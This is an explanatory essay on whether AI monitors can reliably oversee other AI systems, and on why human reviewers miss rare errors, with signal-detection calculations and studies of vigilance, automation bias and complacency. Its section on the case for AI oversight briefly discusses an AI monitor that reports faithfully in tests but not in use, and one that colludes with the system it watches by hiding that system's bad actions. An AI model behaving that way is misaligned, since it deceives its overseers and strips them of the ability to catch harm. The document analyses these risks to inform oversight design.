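# Whether one AI system can reliably oversee another, and why people stop finding errors in decisions that are mostly correct

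## What oversight requires, and the argument for giving it to AI

Overseeing an automated system means checking what it produces or does, and stopping or correcting it when it is wrong. Public agencies and companies use such systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview, and programmers let AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) edit files and run commands. Laws and guidelines commonly assign a person to check for errors. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk.

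One difficulty with this safeguard is that a person who checks a system that is almost always right finds few errors, and may therefore overlook more of those that remain. One proposed remedy is to let other AI systems do the checking. Below, the overseer is the person or AI system that checks, and the overseen system is the one whose outputs or actions the overseer checks. An AI monitor is an AI system that oversees another AI system while that system is in use.

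### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for human oversight that grew out of a summer 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

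The framework describes three levels of oversight, from least to most ambitious. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person must spot an inadequate output and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The dispute over AI monitors is mostly about error detection.

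The Dagstuhl group took its conditions for success from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, an overseer needs causal power (an available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (the overseer knows enough to see when and how to act), self-control (the overseer can choose that action and follow through) and fitting intentions (the overseer wants to reduce the risk). A slightly different division suits machines as well as people: access to the relevant evidence, the ability to recognise an error in it, the will to look, and the power to intervene. The first two make up epistemic access. The will to look covers self-control and intentions, since an overseer whose mind wanders and one who does not care both fail to look.

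An overseer can lack any one of these while having the rest. Evidence is missing when signs of trouble arrive late or are scattered across several systems. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 how an overseer can lack the ability to recognise errors. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU authority, reproduces the passage. Sterz and colleagues give an example of an overseer losing the will to look, in which overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help but drift off. Overseers can also lack power. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's public employment services could formally overrule an algorithm that sorted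 job seekers into three categories, but the EDPS reports that heavy workloads, poor guidance and managers who discouraged or forbade overrides left them without any meaningful ability to do so.

Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. It is doubtful that an AI monitor can be morally responsible for anything, so it would not fit that description. The requirements still apply if they are understood in terms of function. An AI monitor has evidence if it receives the records of what the overseen system did, and it has the ability to recognise errors if it can tell a bad action from a good one in those records. Its counterpart to will is applying that ability to every case and reporting what it finds. It has power if its verdict can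 hold up an action or reach someone who can.

### Approving, watching and auditing

People can approve each of a system's decisions before it takes effect, watch the system run and step in only when needed, or audit a sample of decisions afterwards. Approval is usually called "human in the loop" and watching "human on the loop". The ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI published by the European Commission use both terms. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg uses the same terms and notes that monitoring may cover every output or only selected samples.

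The practical difference is what happens when the overseer does nothing. Under approval, nothing goes ahead until the person acts. This protects against an absent reviewer but also makes the reviewer a bottleneck, and a hurried reviewer can clear the queue by agreeing to everything. A system that is only being watched carries on unless someone objects, so a lapse of attention causes no delay and leaves no trace. An audit comes too late to stop the decision it examines. EDPS treats sampling as a fallback for settings such as welfare distribution, where checking every decision in real time is often impractical. It notes that the harm may already have happened and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no check. It recommends heavier sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

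Audits can still reveal patterns across many decisions, which the other two forms do poorly. A radiologist who corrects one AI-written report helps one patient, whereas a developer who reviews weeks of reports may find that the system has become worse and retrain it. Gaube and colleagues call the radiologist's work real-time oversight and the developer's systemic oversight, and they add a compliance layer for officers who enforce regulations and contracts.

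An AI monitor can review each action before allowing it, watch actions as they happen and raise an alarm, or read logs afterward. It can also pass a case to a human reviewer, which is called escalation.

### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and prevalence

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection task, in which a reviewer tries to pick out a signal (here an error) from a background that resembles it. For example, suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000, catches 6 of the wrong ones and mistakenly stops 20 of the good ones.

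| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Good decision | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all checked items that are bad, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The miss rate is the share of bad items that the overseer lets through, here 4 of 10, or 40%. It equals one minus the hit rate, as *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) states. The false-alarm rate is the share of good items that the overseer stops, here 20 of 990, or about 2%.

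Overall accuracy doesn't show most of this. The reviewer judged 976 of the 1,000 decisions correctly (97.6%), but someone who approved everything unread would score 99% while missing every error.

Prevalence also affects how often a stop is justified. If p is prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of stops that are justified is p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]. In the example, this is 6 of 26, or 23%. If the system improves until only 1 decision in 1,000 is wrong and the reviewer's skill stays the same, the reviewer still stops about 20 good decisions per thousand, but only about one stop in 35 is justified, which makes the work less rewarding. Low prevalence also means that a small sample may contain few errors or none. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. A random tenth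 of the original 1,000 decisions would contain one wrong decision on average, and about one time in three it would contain none.

An overseer can lower the miss rate by getting better at telling bad decisions from good ones, or by demanding less evidence before stopping a decision. Signal detection theory measures these separately, as sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that performance scores alone do not show when a system's design has shifted its users' criterion. Under the standard assumption that the evidence for good and bad decisions follows two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations, which is about 2.3 for the reviewer above. If the same reviewer caught 8 of the 10 errors by becoming stricter, with no gain in skill, the number of good decisions wrongly stopped would rise from 20 to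 about 71. Judging an overseer, human or machine, therefore requires knowing its false-alarm rate as well as its miss rate.

### Four things called fatigue

Writers on oversight often say that reviewers suffer from fatigue, and they use the word for at least four different problems.

Literal tiredness grows with time on a task, and people detect fewer errors as a result. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and Gaube and colleagues cite it as a reason why people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Breaks and shorter shifts are the natural remedy. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and "cool-down" periods after demanding decisions.

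People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. This low-prevalence effect is separate from the decline in vigilance over time, because it does not depend on how long they have been working, and rest would not cure it. The two are easy to confuse. EDPS, for example, combines them when it writes that the rarity of errors can lead to a decline in vigilance over time.

How much a reviewer relies on a trusted machine depends on their experience with it. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to pay attention to other things when a system performs well, and that if nothing bad follows for a while, this habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Even a rested reviewer may already have it in the first minute of a shift. Researchers use the term complacency when people check a reliable system too little, and automation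 bias when people give its output more weight than the other evidence warrants.

Finally, reviewers may have an incentive not to check carefully. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, issued debt notices to welfare recipients by matching tax data with the income they had reported. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to EDPS many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Under those targets, careful review would have counted against even an employee who was alert and sceptical of the system.

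Approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them after many harmless ones, usually has several of these causes at once. Even if an AI monitor does not get tired with time on task, it may still be affected by the rarity of errors, misplaced trust and bad incentives.

### The argument for AI oversight

The case for giving the work to AI systems has five premises:

1. Automated systems make too many decisions for people to check.
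2. People who rarely find errors become worse at finding them.
3. An AI monitor does not tire.
4. The mistakes of an AI monitor differ enough from those of the system it watches.
5. An AI monitor is able to judge that system and will report truthfully what it finds.

Therefore AI systems should do much of the overseeing.

Several of these ideas appear in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, especially at machine scale and speed, so they do not rely on human overseers alone.

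All five premises are at least partly empirical. Premise 1 depends on the number of decisions, how long a proper check takes and how much an organisation will spend. Checking the 1,000 decisions in the example at one minute each would take about two working days. Premise 2 is a claim about human psychology that experiments can test. For the argument to work, Premise 3 must mean that the monitor's miss rate stays steady over long runs and when errors are rare, which has to be measured. The weaker claim that software doesn't get physically tired is close to trivial and doesn't support the argument.

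Premise 4 concerns correlated errors, which are mistakes that two systems make on the same items more often than chance would produce. Suppose an AI monitor misjudges 5% of all decisions, or 50 of the 1,000. If those mistakes fall at random, it will miss an average of 0.5 of the 10 wrong decisions. If it shares the overseen system's blind spots, its 50 mistakes may include all 10, and it will catch none. Its accuracy is 95% in both cases, so settling premise 4 requires testing both systems on the same items.

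Premise 5 combines two claims that need different evidence. Researchers can test how well a monitor judges by giving it cases whose answers they know, although this becomes harder when the overseen system can do things that they cannot check themselves. Truthful reporting is harder to establish, since a monitor might report faithfully in a test but not in use. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may be misaligned too (its behaviour may depart from what its developers intend) and may not report the bad actions of the system it watches. This is one form of collusion, in which an AI overseer helps the overseen system against the people both should serve.

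The conclusion requires only that an AI monitor leave less harm than the human reviewers an organisation could actually employ, at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Premises 1 and 2 count only against the human reviewers. If they hold but premise 4 or 5 fails, neither kind of overseer is adequate, and the organisation would have to narrow what the automated system may do, or not use it. Gaube and colleagues make a similar point about systems of many interacting agents, for which real-time human oversight may be infeasible and developers may have to build in limits before deployment.

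The word "should" also involves a value judgment that no measurement can supply. If the purpose of oversight is to reduce harm, as in the Dagstuhl definition, then the better overseer is the one that reduces harm more, whether it is a person or an AI. But someone who thinks a person must be accountable for a decision to cut off another person's income could accept all five premises and still want a human to do the check.

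## Why people miss errors that are rare

The second premise of the argument for AI oversight is that people who rarely find errors get worse at finding them. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim since the 1940s, by asking people to watch for a signal over long periods and by making their target rare.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols were missing signals on their screens, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth designed an experiment to find out why. In two-hour sessions, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second. About a dozen times every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the volunteers had to press a key. In results published in 1948, volunteers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and over a quarter in each half hour after that, with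 most of the decline occurring within the first hour.

Psychologists have since offered two main explanations. One is that watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can restore it. The other is that watching is dull, so the mind drifts. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews evidence for both. Several studies have found monitoring stressful and mentally demanding, which fits the first explanation. But people's minds also wander more when a task is monotonous, familiar or easy, and it is hard to see why easy work would exhaust attention sooner. In a flight simulator study by Casner and Schooler, pilots thought more about unrelated matters when automation was doing more of the flying and they had nothing to do, although they could have used the time to plan ahead. Both processes could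 occur in the same person, and both get worse with time on the task.

A double jump in Mackworth's task was over in a second, and anyone who looked away at that moment missed it. Most oversight is different, because a loan decision or a proposed change to a program usually stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it. Experiments on visual search are closer to this kind of review, since people look for an object in a picture that stays in view.

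### Rare targets

In an experiment reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see. They almost never reported a tool that wasn't there.

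Those volunteers had no professional training and nothing at stake. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a comparable test on radiologists who read mammograms. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes the method. The team assembled 100 cases, 50 of them with cancer. In one condition, radiologists read them together as a set. In the other, with the radiologists' consent, the team slipped the same cases into the hospital's normal workload over many months, so that cancer remained about as rare as usual. (In North America, screening finds three or four cancers per thousand women.) Radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in the set and 30% of the same cancers in the clinic, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary on HealthManagement.org.

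The images were identical, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. But a clinic also differs from a test session in other ways, including workload and interruptions, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap. Wolfe suggests that rarity could account for perhaps half of the cancers that screening misses, but this is a rough extrapolation from cases chosen to be subtle. He reports similar effects in specialists who read cervical smears. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that newly trained security officers miss rare targets too.

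The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a game in which players search X-rayed luggage for banned items. Of the 78 banned items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer who regularly catches a common kind of error could be missing most errors of a rare kind, and an overall miss rate would hide this.

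### When to stop looking

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has decided how suspicious something must look to count as an error and how long to keep looking. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argue that rarity affects both decisions. As targets became rarer, their observers demanded more evidence before reporting one and gave up sooner when they had found nothing. The observers' ability to distinguish targets from other items did not change.

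Eye-tracking gives some support to this account. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which people often missed rare targets because they never looked directly at them, which would happen if they stopped searching too early. When people did look at a rare target, they were more likely to dismiss it than if such targets had been common. How often each kind of miss occurs may depend on the task. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) gives a different explanation for searches in which the display is moving.

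A simpler possibility is that people see the rare target but press "no" out of habit. In one early experiment, people stopped missing rare targets more often than common ones when they could correct their last answer. Peltier and Becker (2017) report in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that later experimenters could not reproduce that result. They gave 141 students a search task in which 10% of displays contained a target, and found that students who searched longer before answering "absent" tended to be more accurate (the correlation was 0.79). In an earlier experiment they describe, three of the 40 participants found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them.

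Researchers have had little success removing the effect. Having two people search together, forcing slower answers and showing the display in two halves all failed to improve detection of rare targets. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, improved detection but also increased false alarms, which suggests that people had become more willing to say "yes" without getting better at telling targets from other items. Other researchers have tried inserting known targets among the real items, the method tested in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

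### Why overall accuracy rewards missing rare errors

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible will miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer, so these misses are not necessarily due to carelessness. Signal detection theory, introduced above, gives a way to calculate that share.

Let x be how suspicious a decision looks, in standard deviations. With the same two bell curves as before, x is centred on 0 for good decisions and on d′ for bad ones. Take d′ = 2. The reviewer stops every decision with x above a cutoff.

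A reviewer who wants the largest share of correct answers should stop a decision whenever it is more likely to be bad than good. If p is the prevalence of bad decisions and φ is the height of the standard bell curve, the reviewer should stop the decision when

p · φ(x − d′) > (1 − p) · φ(x)

Dividing both sides by p · φ(x) and taking logarithms turns this into

d′x − d′²/2 > ln[(1 − p)/p]

and solving for x gives the best cutoff:

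x* = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The first term puts the cutoff halfway between the two peaks, and the second moves it according to how common bad decisions are. When half of all decisions are bad, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff stays in the middle. As bad decisions become rarer, the logarithm grows and the reviewer needs stronger evidence before stopping a decision.

The reviewer catches the bad decisions that fall above the cutoff. The share caught is Φ(d′ − x*), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The results for d′ = 2 are below.

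| Prevalence | ln[(1 − p)/p] | Cutoff x* | Bad decisions caught | Good decisions stopped | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | Φ(1.00) = 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 2.10 | Φ(−0.10) = 46% | 1.8% | 93% |
| 1% | 4.60 | 3.30 | Φ(−1.30) = 10% | 0.05% | 99.05% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but at 1% prevalence the most accurate strategy is to let through nine out of ten errors. This strategy is only slightly more accurate than approving everything unread, which is right 99% of the time.

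If 10 of 1,000 decisions are bad, a reviewer who keeps the cutoff that was best at 50% prevalence will catch about 8 of the 10 but also stop about 157 good decisions, for an accuracy of 84%. With the cutoff at 3.30, the reviewer will catch only about 1 of the 10 and wrongly stop about 1 in 2,000 good decisions. Accuracy rises to about 99%, so an employer who measures only the share of correct verdicts will see a large improvement. Colleagues whose work was being held up will see one too.

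The calculation treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is k times as bad, the logarithm becomes ln[(1 − p)/(kp)]. At 1% prevalence, a reviewer who considers one miss as bad as 99 false alarms should go back to the middle cutoff, which catches 84% of the errors but wrongly stops those 157 decisions. More skill also helps. With d′ = 3, a reviewer who maximises accuracy catches 93% of errors at 50% prevalence and 49% at 1%, a much smaller but still steep fall.

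Rewarding people for finding rare targets helps, but only partly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, but when the rarer targets carried the higher rewards, prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe explains that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this behaviour, and that telling oneself a rare target is important does not fix it.

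### The pooled evidence

If real reviewers behave like the one in the calculation, their cutoff should move as targets become rarer while their sensitivity stays the same. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* by combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which 40–60% of displays contained a target with one in which 1–30% did.

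The criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is a very large effect for psychology. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. The size of the criterion shift varied a good deal between studies, but the range expected for a new study, 0.10 to 3.50, included only shifts toward a stricter criterion.

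The shift was also about half a standard deviation larger when the gap in prevalence between two conditions was ten percentage points wider. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and security officers, which agrees with the mammography result. Expertise may still make a difference that the analysis failed to detect, but nothing in the pooled data suggests that hiring experts will solve the problem.

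The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may have happened because journals prefer striking results or because the studies used different methods. The team could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Still, publication bias would have to be extreme to explain the whole effect. A more important limitation for oversight is that a good automated system may well make errors less often than targets appeared in these studies. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2–5% of displays, and very few had them in less than 1%.

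### Wandering minds

A stricter criterion describes how people's answers change, but more than one mental process could cause that change. Dewis and colleagues suspected that long runs of displays without a target bore people, who then miss the next target because they are thinking about something else. Participants searched 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls, and were randomly assigned to see a T in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. They never told participants whether an answer was right, because people who had just learned of a mistake might have blamed it on a lapse of attention. The analysis included 60 people.

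People in the low-prevalence group missed more targets, and people in both groups missed more when their minds had wandered. The best-supported statistical model of these misses included mind wandering but not prevalence. The data supported it 8 to 10 times more strongly than models that also included prevalence, and more than 1,000 times more strongly than models that left out mind wandering. Another part of the analysis found a separate effect of prevalence, so Dewis and colleagues concluded more cautiously that rarity increases misses largely through mind wandering but also has some direct effect.

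Mind wandering may still explain fewer of the misses than this suggests. The experimenters assigned prevalence at random but could not assign lapses of attention, so something else, such as a lack of interest in the task, might have caused both the lapses and the misses. Rarity was also not consistently linked to mind wandering. People in the low-prevalence group reported more of it on displays with a target, but there was no clear difference on displays without one, which made up nine-tenths of what that group saw. If long stretches without a target made people's minds wander, the difference should have appeared there as well.

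Mind wandering also doesn't fit the usual pattern of errors very well. It made people worse on both kinds of display, so they missed more targets and raised more false alarms. Rarity normally increases misses but reduces false alarms, and Caruso and colleagues found no consistent loss of sensitivity. Mind wandering could account for some of the misses, but a change in how much evidence people demand better explains why misses rise while false alarms fall.

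Shorter sessions and more varied work might help a reviewer stay attentive, but they would do little for an alert reviewer who misses errors because they have learned to expect almost every decision to be correct.

### When nobody tells the reviewer the answer

In many of these experiments, people learned after every trial whether they were right. Most reviewers never get this feedback, and without it the effect can shrink, disappear or reverse.

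Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the scale, but only a tenth of the next 400 did, and participants weren't told about the change. People who received feedback after each dot became more reluctant to call an ambiguous one blue, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. People who received no feedback became more willing to do so. The researchers call this second effect prevalence-induced concept change, because people widen their idea of what counts as blue as blue dots become scarce.

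Lyu and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to whatever information they have. Someone without feedback notices only that they are pressing "no" more often. They may suspect that they have become too strict and start saying "yes" to doubtful cases. With feedback, the same person learns that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because there are many more chances to make them, and becomes more cautious about saying "yes". A second experiment, in which people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave similar results. But people who had first done the shape task with feedback showed no reversal when the feedback stopped. They seemed to carry over what they had learned about how rare the targets were.

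In more realistic tasks, withholding feedback has usually weakened the low-prevalence effect but not reversed it. Fingerprint examiners missed more rare targets with feedback and showed no shift in either direction without it. Caruso and colleagues describe similar results for spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells. In their pooled data, feedback after each trial increased the shift in criterion by about one standard deviation. They conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces where people seldom learn the correct answer.

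The objection is serious, but it does not rule out the effect. Participants in the mind-wandering experiment had no feedback and still missed more targets when targets were rare. The radiologists missed more than twice as many cancers in the clinic, where, as Wolfe notes, experts get only partial feedback at best. It is therefore reasonable to expect reviewers with little feedback to miss more errors when errors are rare, although the increase may be much smaller than the best-known experiments suggest.

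Feedback at work may also be lopsided. When a reviewer wrongly blocks a programmer's change or holds up a payment, somebody is likely to complain the same day, but a wrong approval may surface months later or not at all. A reviewer who hears mostly about false alarms has good reason to block less, and would then miss more errors, even without feedback on every decision. This is a plausible inference, not an experimental finding. Lyu and colleagues point out that the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback on these shifts still need study.

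### From pictures to code, text and case files

No one in the experiments above had to review a computer program or a benefit claim. Some of the findings apply to that kind of work more easily than others.

The calculation about accuracy carries over best because it does not depend on vision and applies to anyone who must give a yes-or-no verdict on uncertain evidence and treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a reviewer knows that 99% of an AI system's code changes are sound and only wants to be right as often as possible, they should demand strong evidence before rejecting one. The percentages do not carry over, since nobody has shown that a code reviewer has a d′ of 2, or that the evidence from good and bad changes follows two bell curves.

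Deciding when to stop probably matters at least as much in reading as in search. A person can take in much of a picture at a glance but has to read a long file, so a reviewer who expects to find nothing can save a lot of time by skimming. Readers' minds also wander, and Gouraud and colleagues cite experiments in which people whose minds had wandered understood less of a text and reacted less to its difficulties.

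Visual search is a poorer guide to how people recognise an error. Someone looking for a T knows what a T looks like, but an error in a program can take many forms that the reviewer has never seen, and it may be obvious only to someone who understands what the program is for. In a case file, the error may be a missing document, which a reviewer will notice only if they know to expect it. Such errors would be hard to find even if they were common, and rarity makes them harder.

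Rarity affects judgments of borderline cases differently, and there is some direct evidence of this from text. In 2018 experiments by Levari and colleagues, which Lyu and colleagues set out to explain, people without feedback decided whether proposals for scientific studies were unethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject ambiguous ones that they would previously have accepted. A reviewer who screens an AI system's answers for harmful content could drift the same way, flagging milder material as the system improves. Much real reviewing combines searching with judging, so the same person could object too readily to doubtful passages while overlooking a serious error further down the page.

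## Relying on a machine that is usually right

People in most of the experiments above had to find the target without help, but someone overseeing an automated system can usually see the system's answer. For example, a benefit claim comes with a recommendation to refuse it, or a program with a note that it passed its tests. If the system has been right for months, its answer is good evidence, and the overseer may be tempted to accept it without checking.

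Complacency is accepting too much of a system's output without checking it, and automation bias is giving the system's answer too much weight. Rare errors contribute to both problems, because people come to trust a system that is seldom wrong, but both need different remedies from the low-prevalence effect. For example, hiding the system's answer until reviewers have reached their own should reduce automation bias, but it would not help a radiologist who misses tumours because they are rare.

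### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's remark about operators who must check a controller that outperforms them comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argues that designers who see operators as unreliable still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators typically have to monitor the automatic system and, when it isn't working, take over or call someone more experienced.

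Taking over from an automatic controller requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator needs few actions to move a process smoothly to a new level, while a novice's adjustments make it swing around the target. Someone who has only watched the controller for a long time may be a novice again. If the process starts swinging after they take control, they will find it hard to tell whether the original fault or their own handling is the cause. They also usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which makes the job harder than normal operation.

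Operators' knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An operator taking over also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to a sudden failure has to act on very little information.

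Bainbridge called monitoring a computer "an impossible task" when it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account. Nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if designers brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's view should prevail when the two disagree.

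Suppose a system chooses correctly between two equally likely options 95% of the time, a reviewer working alone does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the odds that the system is right are (0.95 × 0.20) to (0.05 × 0.80), or 4.75 to 1. The reviewer will therefore be right more often by siding with the system, unless the evidence against it in a particular case is stronger than 19 to 1 (0.95 to 0.05). A reviewer who never has such evidence will be right most often by always agreeing, but will then catch none of the system's errors.

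Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was not feasible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she thought simulator training should cover general problem-solving strategies. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. The most successful systems might need the most investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

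Bainbridge's paper makes an argument without reporting an experiment, and at least one of its claims is too strong. She cited Mackworth's work to support the claim that nobody can effectively watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's volunteers got worse after the first half hour, but they still caught most of the double jumps. Her point about lost skill applies more directly to pilots and plant operators, who must take control, than to a caseworker who can simply reject a recommendation. But the caseworker still has to recognise a bad recommendation, and that ability may also depend on having decided such cases without help.

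### When other work competes for attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how people monitor automation while they are busy. In four 30-minute sessions, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to notice themselves.

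The researchers defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. Gouraud and colleagues add that participants detected over 70% of malfunctions when they monitored by hand, and substantially fewer when the automation did the monitoring alongside their other tasks.

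When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. If the rarity of failures alone explained the misses, people should have missed them here too. A better explanation is that people with several tasks shifted their attention to the ones they had to do themselves.

Eye-tracking studies support this explanation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. Other researchers moved that display to the centre of the screen, but this did not remove the effect.

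The 1993 experiment compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability changed, so it doesn't show whether people check a machine less when it is more reliable. Merritt and colleagues cite a later study that varied the level of reliability. In that study, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

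People can also check too little without trusting the machine much. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would monitor various automated systems while busy with other work. Their answers correlated with their attitudes towards monitoring (0.42 in magnitude), but not reliably with their scores on an older questionnaire that was mostly about trust in technology. These were predictions about imagined situations, which are weak evidence of how people would behave. Still, a heavy workload could plausibly draw attention away even from a machine that someone distrusts.

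An Eastern Air Lines L-1011 crashed in clear weather after its crew failed to notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. They were concentrating on a landing-gear indicator light that had not come on.

A programmer who approves an AI agent's commands while writing other code is in a similar position to the people with several tasks. A reviewer whose whole job is one queue is closer to those who only had to monitor, and may be less prone to this kind of complacency, although long hours and rare errors could still lead to misses.

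### Following the machine's verdict

Automation bias can affect even people who give a task their full attention. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants perform a simulated flight task using instruments that were always correct. Some participants also had a computer aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect.

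Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Those with it made errors of omission, missing events that the aid did not point out, and errors of commission, following its recommendation even though their training and the instruments contradicted it. A reviewer using an AI tool that flags suspicious lines of code could make both mistakes, by overlooking a bug the tool did not flag or by changing a correct line because the tool flagged it.

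In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who is less accurate than the system should usually side with it. That reasoning does not justify what these participants did, because they had accurate instruments to check the aid against, while the reviewer in the calculation had only an uncertain opinion. When the participants followed the aid despite the instruments, they gave it more weight than the evidence warranted.

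Doctors seldom have evidence as clear as that. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale from normal to highly suspicious. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct 82% and 46% of the time, so experience gave only partial protection. These gaps combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and therefore do not measure how much worse the radiologists did with bad advice than with none.

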